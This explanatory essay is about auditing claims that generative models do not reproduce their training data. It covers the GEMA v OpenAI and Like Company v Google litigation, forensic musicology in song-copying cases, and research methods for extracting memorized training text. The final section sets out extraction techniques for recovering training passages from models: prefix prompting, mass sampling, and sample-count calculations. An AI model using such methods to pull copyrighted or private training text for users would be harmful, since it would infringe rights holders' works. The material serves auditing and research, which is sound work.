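# How to audit claims that generative models never reproduce their training data

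## What the claim says and the ways it can be read

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, images or music on request. A developer trains one on a very large collection of existing material, the training data, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions closely fit that material. Much of the material is under copyright, and *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits over alleged infringement by generative AI. One common defence is that the finished model has learned general patterns and does not reproduce the works it was trained on. This is a non-memorization claim, and an audit is an attempt by people outside the company to find out whether it is true.

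The claim "this model never reproduces its training data" can be read in several ways, and evidence that refutes one reading may not refute another.

### From weights to an answer

The internal numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. For language models, the kind behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a German judgment over song lyrics gives an unusually detailed account of how weights turn into an answer: LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), from the regional court in Munich. The software cuts the user's request, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then computes a score for each token that might come next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for a setting called temperature,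 the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, runs the whole text through the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance, and some systems sample only from the k most likely tokens. One prompt can give different answers because each pick depends on a random number, and the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, can change between requests. Image and music generators are built differently, but they also use random numbers, so one request can produce many different pictures or songs.

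Small uncertainties multiply over a long passage. If a model gives each correct next token of a 50-token verse a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the whole verse word for word in about 60% of attempts, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it does so in only about 0.5% of attempts, or roughly one in 200, so a tester who asked twenty times would most likely never see the exact verse.

### Memorization, reproduction and extraction

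Memorization is the encoding of a particular training example in a model in a way that lets the model output the example or a close copy. Reproduction is when an output matches a training example closely enough to count as a copy under a stated rule. Lawyers often call this regurgitation. Copyright statutes use "reproduction" more broadly, for the making of any copy, even one inside a machine. Extraction is when a tester deliberately recovers a training example by querying the model.

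Lemley and Cooper treat extraction as the observable consequence of memorization. Successful extraction is much stronger evidence that a model memorized a text than failed extraction is that it didn't. If a tester extracts a long verse from a model that has no access to the web, and coincidence is not a serious possibility, then the model had memorized the verse. If the tester gets nothing, the verse may still be encoded, and a different prompt or many more attempts might extract it.

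The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) recorded as an undisputed fact that, at least in individual cases, suitable prompts lead models to produce outputs partly identical to training texts. One reason it gave is that a text may appear on many web pages and so enter the training data more than once. It also recorded that researchers have found no complete remedy.

### Five parts to fix before testing

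Written out in full, a non-memorization claim has this form: for every work w in a set W and every prompt x in a set X, the chance that the object O answers x with a copy of w, under a rule C, is at most ε. The slogan leaves W, X, O and C unspecified. The word "never" perhaps sets ε to zero, a limit that no language model could meet.

The object O is the thing under test, which may be a bare model or the service that customers use. A bare model consists of the weights and the computation that yields probabilities. The service adds sampling, the company's own instructions, often a live web search, and usually filters that block some outputs, so a claim can be true of the service and false of the model inside it. GEMA, the German collecting society that sued OpenAI in Munich, complained that OpenAI blurred the line between the model, the decoding step that turns probabilities into words, and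 the chatbot as a whole. OpenAI replied that its technology has no decoding algorithm downstream of the model. The distinction matters in practice because users can sometimes remove the outer layers. *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright* points out that a model run on one's own machine has probably lost the refusals and keyword filters of the hosted service.

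Web search creates the opposite error. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its news articles. Gemini can fetch web pages while it composes an answer, so a copied sentence may come from a page it has just retrieved, and is then no evidence of what the weights store. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) criticised the Hungarian court's questions for conflating chatbot, language model and search engine. To rule out retrieved text, GEMA's lawyers disabled online search in the custom versions of ChatGPT they used, and no search took place in any of the tests behind their main exhibit.

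W, the set of works, may be the entire training collection, a genre, or a list of titles. GEMA sued over nine well-known German songs and alleged that memorization affects at least 1% of the training data. If that is roughly right, a model could reproduce a famous song almost in full even though most documents in a random sample showed no memorization, and an average across documents would be of little use to the songwriter. OpenAI objected that GEMA had deliberately picked a small, minor section of its repertoire. The objection is fair when the question is how common memorization is, since nine chosen songs cannot show that, but they are more than enough to refute a claim about all works.

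A rule C has to say what counts as a copy. OpenAI argued that nearly all of the outputs were "hallucinations", meaning content the model had made up, rather than word-for-word renderings. GEMA blamed the changes on random sampling and maintained that the model held the lyrics intact. The court's order against OpenAI covers the lyrics in whole or in part, and its section on outputs also covers altered versions. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, proposed a different test in Like Company. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it, an answer may relate the facts of an article but may not recognisably reuse its form of expression so far that the reader no longer needs the original. The publisher's own example probably doesn't reuse enough to fail that test. According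 to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, it was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini had added a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned.

The permitted prompts, X, range from a plain question to thousands of automated attempts that feed the model the opening of a work. GEMA's lawyers asked for the lyrics of a named song, then for its chorus and verses. For some tests they also set up a custom chatbot and told it that it was an "expert in song lyrics" who knew all lyrics and could give them correctly and completely. OpenAI argued that this role and the repeated attempts had provoked the results. The court held that responsibility for an output may shift to a user who provokes it, but that simple prompts like these do not shift it. X must exclude prompts that paste in a verse and ask for it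 back, because the results reveal nothing about the weights.

The remaining term, ε, defines "never". It can't usefully be zero, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible text has some tiny chance of appearing, including songs that nobody had written when training ended. "Never" must therefore mean "less often than some number", and the number needs a unit, such as copies per answer or copies per work tested. Even at one copy per million answers, a service that gave a hundred million answers a day would produce a hundred copies daily.

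The claim can be much stronger or weaker depending on the choice made for each of its five parts. In all the readings below, web search is off and "no copy" means that copies occur no more often than a stated, very low rate.

| Reading, from weakest to strongest | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The developer did not design the system to return training works | Internal documents or training methods that aim at word-for-word recall |
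| Ordinary users of the filtered service rarely receive a copy | A representative sample of real conversations with more copies than the stated rate |
| No plain request to the service yields a copy of any training work | A song's lyrics in answer to "What are the lyrics of this song?" |
| No prompt at all, however contrived, gets a copy out of the service | One successful extraction through the public service |
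| The bare model yields no copy, even without filters | One successful extraction from the unfiltered model |
| The weights encode no particular training work | Any of the extractions above, once coincidence is ruled out; failure to extract does not confirm the reading |

Developers' statements in court tend to match the bottom row of the table at first and the weaker claims higher up under questioning. OpenAI told LG München I that its model (in translation) "does not store or copy any specific training data", which is the strongest reading if taken at face value. Yet OpenAI also told the court that it could not completely prevent the generation of training data, because nobody can undo a finished training run and, on current research, no method makes a model unlearn a particular text. That admission contradicts every reading on which no prompt ever produces a copy. OpenAI's further statement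 that models are not designed to regenerate training data belongs in the top row. GEMA also quoted the company as calling memorization a "rare bug", which would fit the second row if it included a number.

Google made a similar argument when the EU court heard Like Company in March 2026. Hong, reporting for Courthouse News, quotes Google's lawyer as saying that the model "constructs text probabilistically". That is compatible with reproducing training data, since a model can construct a memorized verse probabilistically, with a probability close to one at each step. When asked about memorized text, the lawyer acknowledged that it cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles in this case. Google's defence was therefore only that there was no evidence the model had reproduced one publisher's articles, which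 is a narrower claim than any of the general readings in the table.

### Whether a work can be "in" the weights

OpenAI's two statements are consistent only if storing a work is different from being able to produce it. OpenAI argued that researchers use "memorization" merely as a name for a model's ability to generate training text in response to certain inputs. It said that no identifiable set of data in the model embodies the lyrics, and that the probability of a given sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. GEMA described the model as a fixed mathematical function that always returns the same probabilities for the same input, with the randomness added afterwards.

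LG München I sided with GEMA on 11 November 2025, though it rejected separate claims based on the lyricists' personality rights. The parties agreed that the nine lyrics had been in the training data of both models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court held that comparing the original lyrics with the outputs of simple prompts was enough to establish memorization. It also held that memorization is itself a copy under copyright law, because the work is physically fixed in the parameters and technical means can make it perceptible. Nobody therefore has to locate a separate record of the song. The court refused to apply the text and data mining exception, which allows some copying for automated analysis, to copies that arise in training the model.

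A week earlier, on 4 November (Vislie 2026, *AI-trening*), the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in Getty Images v Stability AI. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The cases involved different models, different kinds of work and different statutes, so both courts may have been right. Neither ruling supports a general claim about whether models contain their training data. US courts have not yet decided the question, according to Lemley and Cooper.

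Scholars are also divided. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, reports that most German and international writing treats memorization as a copy in the legal sense, while a minority objects that no one can identify a specific work within the parameters. Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* describes the sceptics as arguing that the information is atomised and comes together only in response to a particular prompt. The Munich court rejected that argument again when Suno, the music generator company, raised it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, thinks the OpenAI ruling stretches the idea of reproduction far beyond its purpose.

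The objection about location seems weak, because a compressed music file is still a copy even though a person could not pick out the sound by inspecting the file. The role of the prompt is a better reason for doubt. If a long, carefully built prompt supplies much of the text, the output is poor evidence that the weights supplied it. A request that contains only a song's title supplies almost none of the text, which is why the simplicity of GEMA's prompts mattered so much to its case.

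Neither argument settles whether a model contains a copy of a work that has never appeared in its outputs. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional view, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. A work that could be recovered only with enormous effort would not legally count as a copy, even if the weights encode it. They find that result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has previously represented Stability AI in another case.) The Munich court also began its analysis with outputs.

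However, there can be evidence of memorization even without an output. LG München I noted that OpenAI's programming interface can return the probabilities that softmax assigns, before temperature and sampling affect them. Someone with full access to these probabilities could check the probability of each token in a verse, given the tokens before it. Probabilities close to 1 throughout a long and unusual passage would point to memorization, even if a filter kept the passage from every user. If the probabilities were unremarkable and no prompt produced the passage, nobody could test the claim that the work is "in" the weights.

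European law may not resolve the matter soon. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court saw no need to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, partly because Like Company was already pending there and would clarify it. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) came in that case on 3 November 2026, two months after it was due. It advises the judges to dismiss the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and training is not an "online use" of them. Szpunar adds, for completeness, that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He also discusses "the trained model in itself", but treats it as one of the hypothetical matters and warns that some of his views on these are provisional. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet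 to give its judgment. If the judges follow it, they will rule on what chatbots do with retrieved articles and leave the question of copies in model weights undecided. GEMA v OpenAI is on appeal to the Higher Regional Court of Munich.

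## How forensic musicologists decide whether a song was copied

An auditor who suspects a model of reproducing a song has to compare the output with the original. Courts have compared songs by human songwriters in this way for more than a century. The two sides usually hire forensic musicologists, who analyse songs for lawyers and testify at trials.

In *Sheeran v Chokri* (2022), a High Court of Justice case over Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You", Mr Justice Zacaroli explained that experts help by collecting examples of the disputed musical elements from other songs. Only the court can decide whether the similarities point to copying.

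### The comparison, step by step

In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) divides the procedure into three stages: transcription, filtration and comparison. In practice, the expert compares the songs both before and after filtering.

Transcription means writing both songs out as notes. For a recorded song, the expert has to decide which notes belong to the melody and which belong only to the performance. For example, a singer may slide through a short extra note on the way to the next one.

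Copyright in a composition (the melody, harmony and rhythm) is separate from copyright in a sound recording of it. In the United States, the recording's copyright covers only copies of the recorded sounds, so a band that plays a convincing imitation from scratch can infringe the copyright in the composition but not in the recording. Schneider's *Fake Drake* describes a hypothetical AI-generated rap in a synthetic Kanye West voice, with music and lyrics completely different from anything West has released. Many listeners would think it was West's work, but a musicologist who compared the notes would find no copied composition.

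For some older songs, the composition is only what the publisher wrote down. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the trust that owns the guitarist Randy Wolfe's rights alleged that Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". Wolfe's publisher had registered "Taurus" in 1967 by depositing one page of sheet music, under a statute that did not protect recordings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that this page defined the copyright, so the jury could not judge similarity from recordings by Wolfe's band, which contained further embellishments.

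Next the expert puts both songs in the same key and adjusts their note lengths so they can be compared. People recognise a tune when someone sings it higher or faster, but a count of matching note names would miss the similarity. The disputed phrases in the Sheeran case start on C sharp and F sharp, and the judgment transposes both to A minor. In the Led Zeppelin trial, the defence expert, Lawrence Ferrara, halved the length of every note in "Taurus" so that the two openings lined up.

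The expert then aligns the passages beat by beat and compares melody, rhythm, harmony and structure. Structure includes whether a phrase opens the chorus in both songs, or is the hook in one and a passing detail in the other. Courts have traditionally given most weight to melody and lyrics, according to *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023).

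Filtration often changes the result more than any other step. The expert searches earlier music, which lawyers call prior art, for the material the two songs share. If dozens of earlier songs contain a phrase, the later composer could have taken it from any of them or arrived at it alone, so the expert discounts it. The expert also discounts scales, standard chord sequences and stock rhythms, then weighs what remains by its length, how unusual it is, and how prominent it is in each song.

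Take two invented phrases in A minor, each with eight notes of equal length:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier song | A | C | D | E | F | D | B | E |
| Later song | A | C | D | E | G | D | C | E |

Six of the eight notes match, or 75%. Suppose the expert finds the rising figure A–C–D–E in many older songs and removes it from both phrases. Then only two of the remaining four notes match, or 50%. Those two notes are not next to each other, so the remaining parts of the phrases share no step from one note to the next. If a composer picked those four notes at random from the seven notes of the scale, at least two would match about one time in ten. Real melodies are less varied than random picks, so coincidences of this size are probably more common.

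Now suppose the later song had instead gone B–G–B–G–F–D–B–E. It would share only four notes with the earlier song, a raw count of 50%. But this phrase would be better evidence of copying than the one with the higher raw count, because the four shared notes are F–D–B–E, the part for which the expert found no prior art, and they appear complete and in order.

Filtration can also go too far, because almost any melody is made of common pieces if the pieces are small enough. US law therefore protects an original selection and arrangement of common elements. In the Led Zeppelin case, the majority held that Wolfe's side had never presented a selection-and-arrangement theory at trial. Two judges dissented on this point because they thought it was the plaintiff's central theory and the jury had never had a proper chance to consider it.

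### What the comparison has to prove

To decide infringement, American courts ask whether the defendant actually took material from the plaintiff's song (copying in fact) and whether the defendant took enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar (unlawful appropriation). English courts similarly require actual copying and the taking of a "substantial part", which the High Court of Justice described as a matter of quality, not quantity.

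Neither copying nor similarity alone amounts to infringement. A songwriter who borrows a blues scale from a particular record has copied, but has taken nothing that anyone owns. Under the defence of independent creation, a songwriter who independently writes a melody identical to an older one has not infringed, and Yuan and colleagues note that both composers would then hold a copyright.

Musicologists filter out common material for two reasons. It is weak evidence of copying because it has many other possible sources, and the plaintiff's copyright doesn't cover it. Usually both reasons apply, but if a plaintiff had built a song on an obscure folk tune, the same tune in the defendant's song might be good evidence of copying even though the plaintiff didn't own it.

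Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of copying. They usually rely on similarities that would be unlikely without copying, and on access, meaning the defendant's opportunity to encounter the earlier work. Showing that the earlier song was uploaded is not enough on its own. In the Sheeran case, the judge, Zacaroli, observed that people upload tens of thousands of new songs every day, and held that infringement requires the defendant to have actually heard the earlier work.

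A songwriter who sincerely denies copying a song can still be liable for infringing its copyright. In Bright Tunes v Harrisongs (1976), the judge compared George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, and called them the same song with different words. The judge did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately, but found that his subconscious knew the tune "already had worked in a song his conscious mind did not remember", and Harrison lost. English courts also recognise subconscious copying, but the claimant has to prove that the defendant was familiar with the earlier work.

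Sometimes a plaintiff has almost no evidence of access and relies on striking similarity, meaning resemblance too close to be plausibly explained without copying. Ronald Selle did this in Selle v Gibb, where he claimed that the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" copied his unpublished "Let It End". His expert testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. The Bee Gees called no expert, and the jury found for Selle. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and in 1984 the appeals court agreed. It held that striking similarity must rule out coincidence, independent creation and a common earlier source, and that Selle's expert had not shown how unusual the shared passages were in popular music. To meet that standard, an expert has to search other songs for the shared passages as well as list the matches.

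For years the Ninth Circuit followed the inverse ratio rule, which required less similarity from plaintiffs who had strong proof of access. It abandoned the rule in the Led Zeppelin case because the rule "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts and the parties", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020). The jury had found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar, and the band won. Likewise, proof that a song was in a model's training data shows that copying was possible, but does not make a weak resemblance any stronger.

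Gray v Hudson concerned a repeating eight-note figure in Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" that resembled one in the Christian rap song "Joyful Noise". A jury found infringement. *Copyright Infringement Analysis in Music* (Christian, 2021) cites the case as one of several in which artists faced millions of dollars in damages over songs that shared only very basic features, or merely a "feel". The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2022 because the figures shared only common musical building blocks, such as a steady rhythm and notes from a minor scale, arranged in a conventional way. The court would not let one songwriter own those elements.

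### Access and coincidence weighed together

The Sheeran case shows the whole method applied to a few notes. In "Shape of You", Sheeran repeats "Oh I" on a rising A–C–D–E (with both songs written in the same key), singing each note twice. "Oh Why", a 2015 song by Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue, sets its title phrase to the same four notes. Both songs double the melody at the octave and follow the phrase with a sung response, and the words sound nearly the same.

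Zacaroli also found important differences. "Oh Why" begins its phrase after a short rest, so it has seven notes instead of eight and the stress falls on "why", while in Sheeran's phrase it falls on "Oh". Chokri's song is slow and dark, and Sheeran's is fast and bright. The responses differ in both melody and rhythm.

The judge then asked where else the phrase could have come from. The four notes open the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale found throughout pop, rock, folk and blues. Chokri's side claimed nothing comparable had appeared in 250 years. Sheeran's expert, Anthony Ricigliano, found the same tune in Britney Spears's "(You Drive Me) Crazy", although not within a single bar. Sheeran had used the rising pattern, without the repeated notes, in at least five earlier songs. The looped bass line that played while Sheeran and two co-writers composed the song also repeated the same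 notes.

The court had recordings from the writing session, evidence that most disputes lack. The judgment, available at BAILII, a free archive of British and Irish case law, describes a voice note from 11:46 that morning in which Sheeran sings "heya" to the disputed notes. Sheeran and a co-writer remembered worrying that an idea was too close to "No Diggity", a 1990s hit with a similar chant. At 12:29 Sheeran recorded the line as "Oh I". Zacaroli thought it inherently likely that the phrase had developed from "No Diggity".

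There was little evidence that Sheeran had access to "Oh Why". BBC Radio 6 Music had played it twice, late at night. The song had 12,914 views after more than two years on YouTube, and nobody had sent it to Sheeran or his manager.

The judge, Zacaroli, weighed access and similarity together. Limited evidence of access may be enough to make the defendant explain the resemblance if the older song is highly individual or intricate and the newer one is very close to it, but not if the older song is simple and uses common elements. This approach differs from the abandoned American rule because it concerns whether copying took place, not how much similarity makes copying unlawful. Zacaroli found that Sheeran had not copied the song, either deliberately or subconsciously. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Sheeran would have won on deliberate copying even if the burden of explanation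 had shifted to him.

Finding out whether a songwriter had heard an earlier song can take a long investigation. When a model's training data is known, an auditor can search it for the song instead. The auditor still has to rule out coincidence and common sources as explanations for the similarity.

### Where experts disagree

Qualified experts can analyse the same bars and reach opposite conclusions. In the Led Zeppelin trial, the plaintiff's expert, Alexander Stewart, found five kinds of similarity between the openings of the two songs. Both have a descending chromatic line (one that moves by the smallest steps on a piano) that skips the note E and returns to the home note A. The notes in this line have the same lengths in both songs. Both also contain the two-note sequences A–B, B–C and C–F sharp, use runs of quavers, and have certain pitches in the same proportions.

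Ferrara, for the defence, called the compositions completely distinct. The notes before and after the two-note sequences differ between the songs, so Ferrara compared the match to calling "crab" and "absent" similar because both contain "ab". Ferrara gave matching proportions of pitches as little weight as the fact that "senator" and "treason" use the same letters. The objection seems right for both kinds of match, since two-note sequences are far too short to identify a source. It is weaker against the descending line, where several shared details occur together. The defence's argument there depended on how common such lines are.

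The disagreement in the Sheeran case started with the transcription. The singer of "Oh Why" briefly sings a B between the A and the C. Christian Siddell, the expert for Chokri's side, treated the B as a feature of performance and left it out, which made the two tunes look more alike. Zacaroli could hear it clearly each time and counted it as part of the melody. Siddell had also written in a preliminary opinion that Sheeran's phrase could be seen as developing a hummed motif from earlier in "Shape of You", but he did not repeat this in his expert report for the court.

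In Williams v Gaye, the "Blurred Lines" case, a jury found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* (McBrearty, 2023) describes the expert testimony as diametrically opposed and calls the verdict wrong. One of the three appeal judges dissented, writing that the Gaye family's expert had "cherry-picked brief snippets" to make unprotectable elements look like a pattern.

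These disputes arise because the expert chooses which passages to compare, which notes count as melody, and how short a shared fragment must be to dismiss as common. Even when each choice is reasonable, an expert paid by one side can make most of them in that side's favour. A judge or jury often sees only the two finished comparisons.

### Testing similarity against past verdicts

Researchers have tried to find out whether measured or perceived similarity predicts what courts decide. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) took 20 cases about melody, of which plaintiffs had won seven. They cut each melody into short strings of pitch intervals (the distances between successive notes) and gave each string a weight that rose with its rarity in a collection of songs. Their worked example uses the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". A repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones has a rarity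 weight of 1.57, whereas a repeated note followed by a fall of two semitones has only 0.16. One of their measures is

similarity = W(both) / [W(both) + W(plaintiff's only)],

where W(both) is the total weight of the strings that occur in both songs and W(plaintiff's only) is the weight of those that occur only in the plaintiff's. This does in arithmetic roughly what an expert does in filtration, since common strings hardly affect the result. New material in the defendant's song does not lower the score, which suits a law that forbids taking even a part. The best version of the algorithm, which used a collection of 14,063 pop songs, matched 18 of the 20 verdicts.

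Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, tested a simpler measure on the same 20 cases. They used an alignment method that biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences, ignored rhythm, and calculated

percent melodic identity = 100 × (number of identical notes) / (average length of the two melodies).

The invented phrases in the table above would score 75%. Courts had found no infringement in 11 of the 13 cases that scored below 50%, and infringement in five of the seven that scored above it, so the measure matched 16 of 20 verdicts. Factors other than melody explained the exceptions. In Selle v Gibb, the plaintiff couldn't prove access. In Grand Upright v Warner, the lyrics were substantially similar. In Fantasy v Fogerty, John Fogerty was accused of copying a song he had written himself.

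Yuan and colleagues used 40 cases decided between 1915 and 2018 in seven jurisdictions. Plaintiffs had won 18 of them. The researchers asked 28 people to listen to full recordings of the disputed passages. Another 23 heard only the melodies, played on a synthetic piano in the same key and at the same tempo, and separately read the lyrics. Participants rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 and said whether they thought the later song infringed. The researchers also compared the songs using percent melodic identity and Musly, a program that compares the overall sound of recordings. *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) was an earlier study with 17 cases and 20 listeners.

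| Study and measure | Verdicts matched | Score from always guessing the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pendzich and Müllensiefen: melody weighted by rarity | 18 of 20 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Savage and colleagues: identical notes | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2020: identical notes | 12 of 17 (71%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023: identical notes | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
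| Yuan and colleagues, 2023: overall sound (Musly) | 27 of 40 (68%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023: listeners' average similarity ratings, full recordings | 33 of 40 (83%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

These percentages would probably be lower on new cases, because Pendzich and Müllensiefen, and later Yuan and colleagues, chose the cut-off that best separated the cases they were scoring. The samples are also small. In 2023, listeners scored 83% and percent melodic identity 75%, a difference of three cases. At its best cut-off of 44.6%, percent melodic identity flagged 14 of the 18 infringing pairs but also six of the 22 non-infringing ones.

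The 83% also comes from averaging many people's ratings. Individual participants' yes-or-no answers on infringement matched the court's decision only 57.9% of the time for full recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics, and they leaned towards no infringement. Nearly all participants were native Chinese speakers. Only 11 of the 51 had more than two years of musical experience, so the results are little guide to how trained musicians would judge.

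Yuan and colleagues had expected the melody-only versions to predict verdicts best, because courts have stressed melody. Full recordings did better, but they may not be the better guide to whether a composition was copied, since judges and jurors who have heard the recordings may be swayed by the same production and instruments. In an earlier experiment that Yuan and colleagues describe, Lund kept the melodies of two disputed pairs unchanged but altered features such as tempo and orchestration, and listeners changed their minds about infringement.

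A verdict is a poor measure of whether anyone copied. McBrearty would credit an algorithm for disagreeing with the "Blurred Lines" jury. The "signature phrase" in that case had a percent melodic identity of 45%, which according to Yuan and colleagues is not significantly higher than for two random melodies from the same scales (p = 0.2). Verdicts also depend on whether the defendant had access to the earlier song, which can't be measured by comparing notes.

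Cases that reach a verdict are also unusually hard, because people tend to settle when copying is obvious and drop claims that are hopeless. In one of the 40 cases, the Japanese dispute Harumaki Gohan v Mori, the two melodies were 100% identical, and the case never went to a judge because the publisher admitted infringement. In the 2020 study, listeners were right nearly every time about randomly paired songs that had never been in dispute. Similarity measures may therefore do better on ordinary material than the 75% and 83% figures suggest, and an auditor cannot use either figure as an accuracy rate for model outputs.

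### Why no number of shared notes decides a case

Each court decision depended on facts that a count of matching notes leaves out. "My Sweet Lord" and "He's So Fine" share more than half their notes by the percent melodic identity measure, yet listeners to the full recordings rated their similarity below 2 out of 5, and Harrison lost. In Vargas v Pfizer, the defendant won even though the two drum patterns were nearly identical, because the pattern was too common to rule out independent creation. A fixed limit of six notes, for example, would treat a six-note scale the same as a highly original six-note theme.

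Musicologists add that a note's meaning depends on the music around it. McBrearty objects that percent melodic identity ignores rhythm and harmony. The matched notes in "Got to Give It Up" sit over the home chord, which sounds settled, while those in "Blurred Lines" sit over the dominant, the chord that creates tension before a return home. McBrearty considers identical pitches less alike when their harmonic roles are opposite. McBrearty also objects to software that detects one artist's influence in a generated track, because a percentage of resemblance doesn't show whether anyone owns the shared material. McBrearty sells the expert opinions that such software might replace, but the objection holds regardless. Savage and colleagues, too, say that algorithms should not replace trial by jury.

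This is a good argument for having an expert interpret a score, but a weaker one for leaving the expert's judgment untested. None of these studies tested forensic musicologists, so we can't use them to estimate how often a musicologist who reports copying is wrong. Yuan and colleagues suggest building better test sets from cover versions, or from songs that researchers have altered by known amounts. Researchers could give musicologists pairs from such a set, mixed with pairs by composers who could not have heard each other's work, without telling them which pairs were which or which side was paying.

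## How researchers extract memorized training examples

Machine-learning researchers can test a model for copying by giving it the same prompt thousands of times, which a musicologist cannot do with a composer suspected of plagiarism.

### Two basic tests

In discoverable extraction, the tester already has a text from the training data. The tester cuts a 100-token passage in half, gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix, about 38 English words) and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix). The usual version takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) and counts a success only if all 50 suffix tokens match. Developers routinely publish the success rate when they release a model, according to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024).

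The alternative is to give the model little or no prompt, collect a very large amount of output, and search the training data for matches. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and looked for 50-token sequences that also occur in the training data. They generated 500 times as much text with one model, GPT-Neo 6B, and recovered more than 30 million different sequences. (The number in a model's name usually gives its weights in billions.) They counted each sequence only once, because counting repeats would greatly overstate the leakage from a model that produced one memorized passage thousands of times.

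Free generation can turn up copied passages that nobody thought to test for. It also shows how often a model emits training text unprompted. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, puts this at about 1–5% of tokens for models with around 1.5 billion weights. But the test misses text that the model produces only after a particular cue. For example, a model could have memorized a song word for word but never output it during the test because none of the generated texts began with the song's first line. Identifying copied passages also requires searching the training data. Testers of closed models have to search a substitute collection, so they miss every copied passage that the substitute lacks.

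In discoverable extraction, the tester prompts the model with part of a text, so the method misses any text the tester doesn't have or doesn't think to try. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting books from production language models* that it also works poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to half a passage instead of completing it. A chatbot may therefore fail to produce a text even if it has memorized it.

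The length of the suffix also matters, because a capable model can guess a short continuation it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of an open model, OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 from articles written after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so ordinary predictability could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%. The 0.04% figure came from a single match, and that text turned out to have been in the training data.

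### From one attempt to many

Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no, but most users receive random samples. Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely a sample is to reproduce the suffix. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p₅₀, each calculated with the true text before it, one sample reproduces the whole suffix with probability

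q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

One sample fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At least one of them therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To reach a chosen probability P of at least one success, the tester needs n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q) samples.

Random sampling reproduces the earlier 50-token verse, with its probability of 0.9 per token, about once in 194 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515). An auditor who samples 194 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs about 580 samples for a 95% chance. Greedy decoding reproduces it every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely. For this verse, a greedy test therefore greatly overstates how often a user would receive a copy under random sampling.

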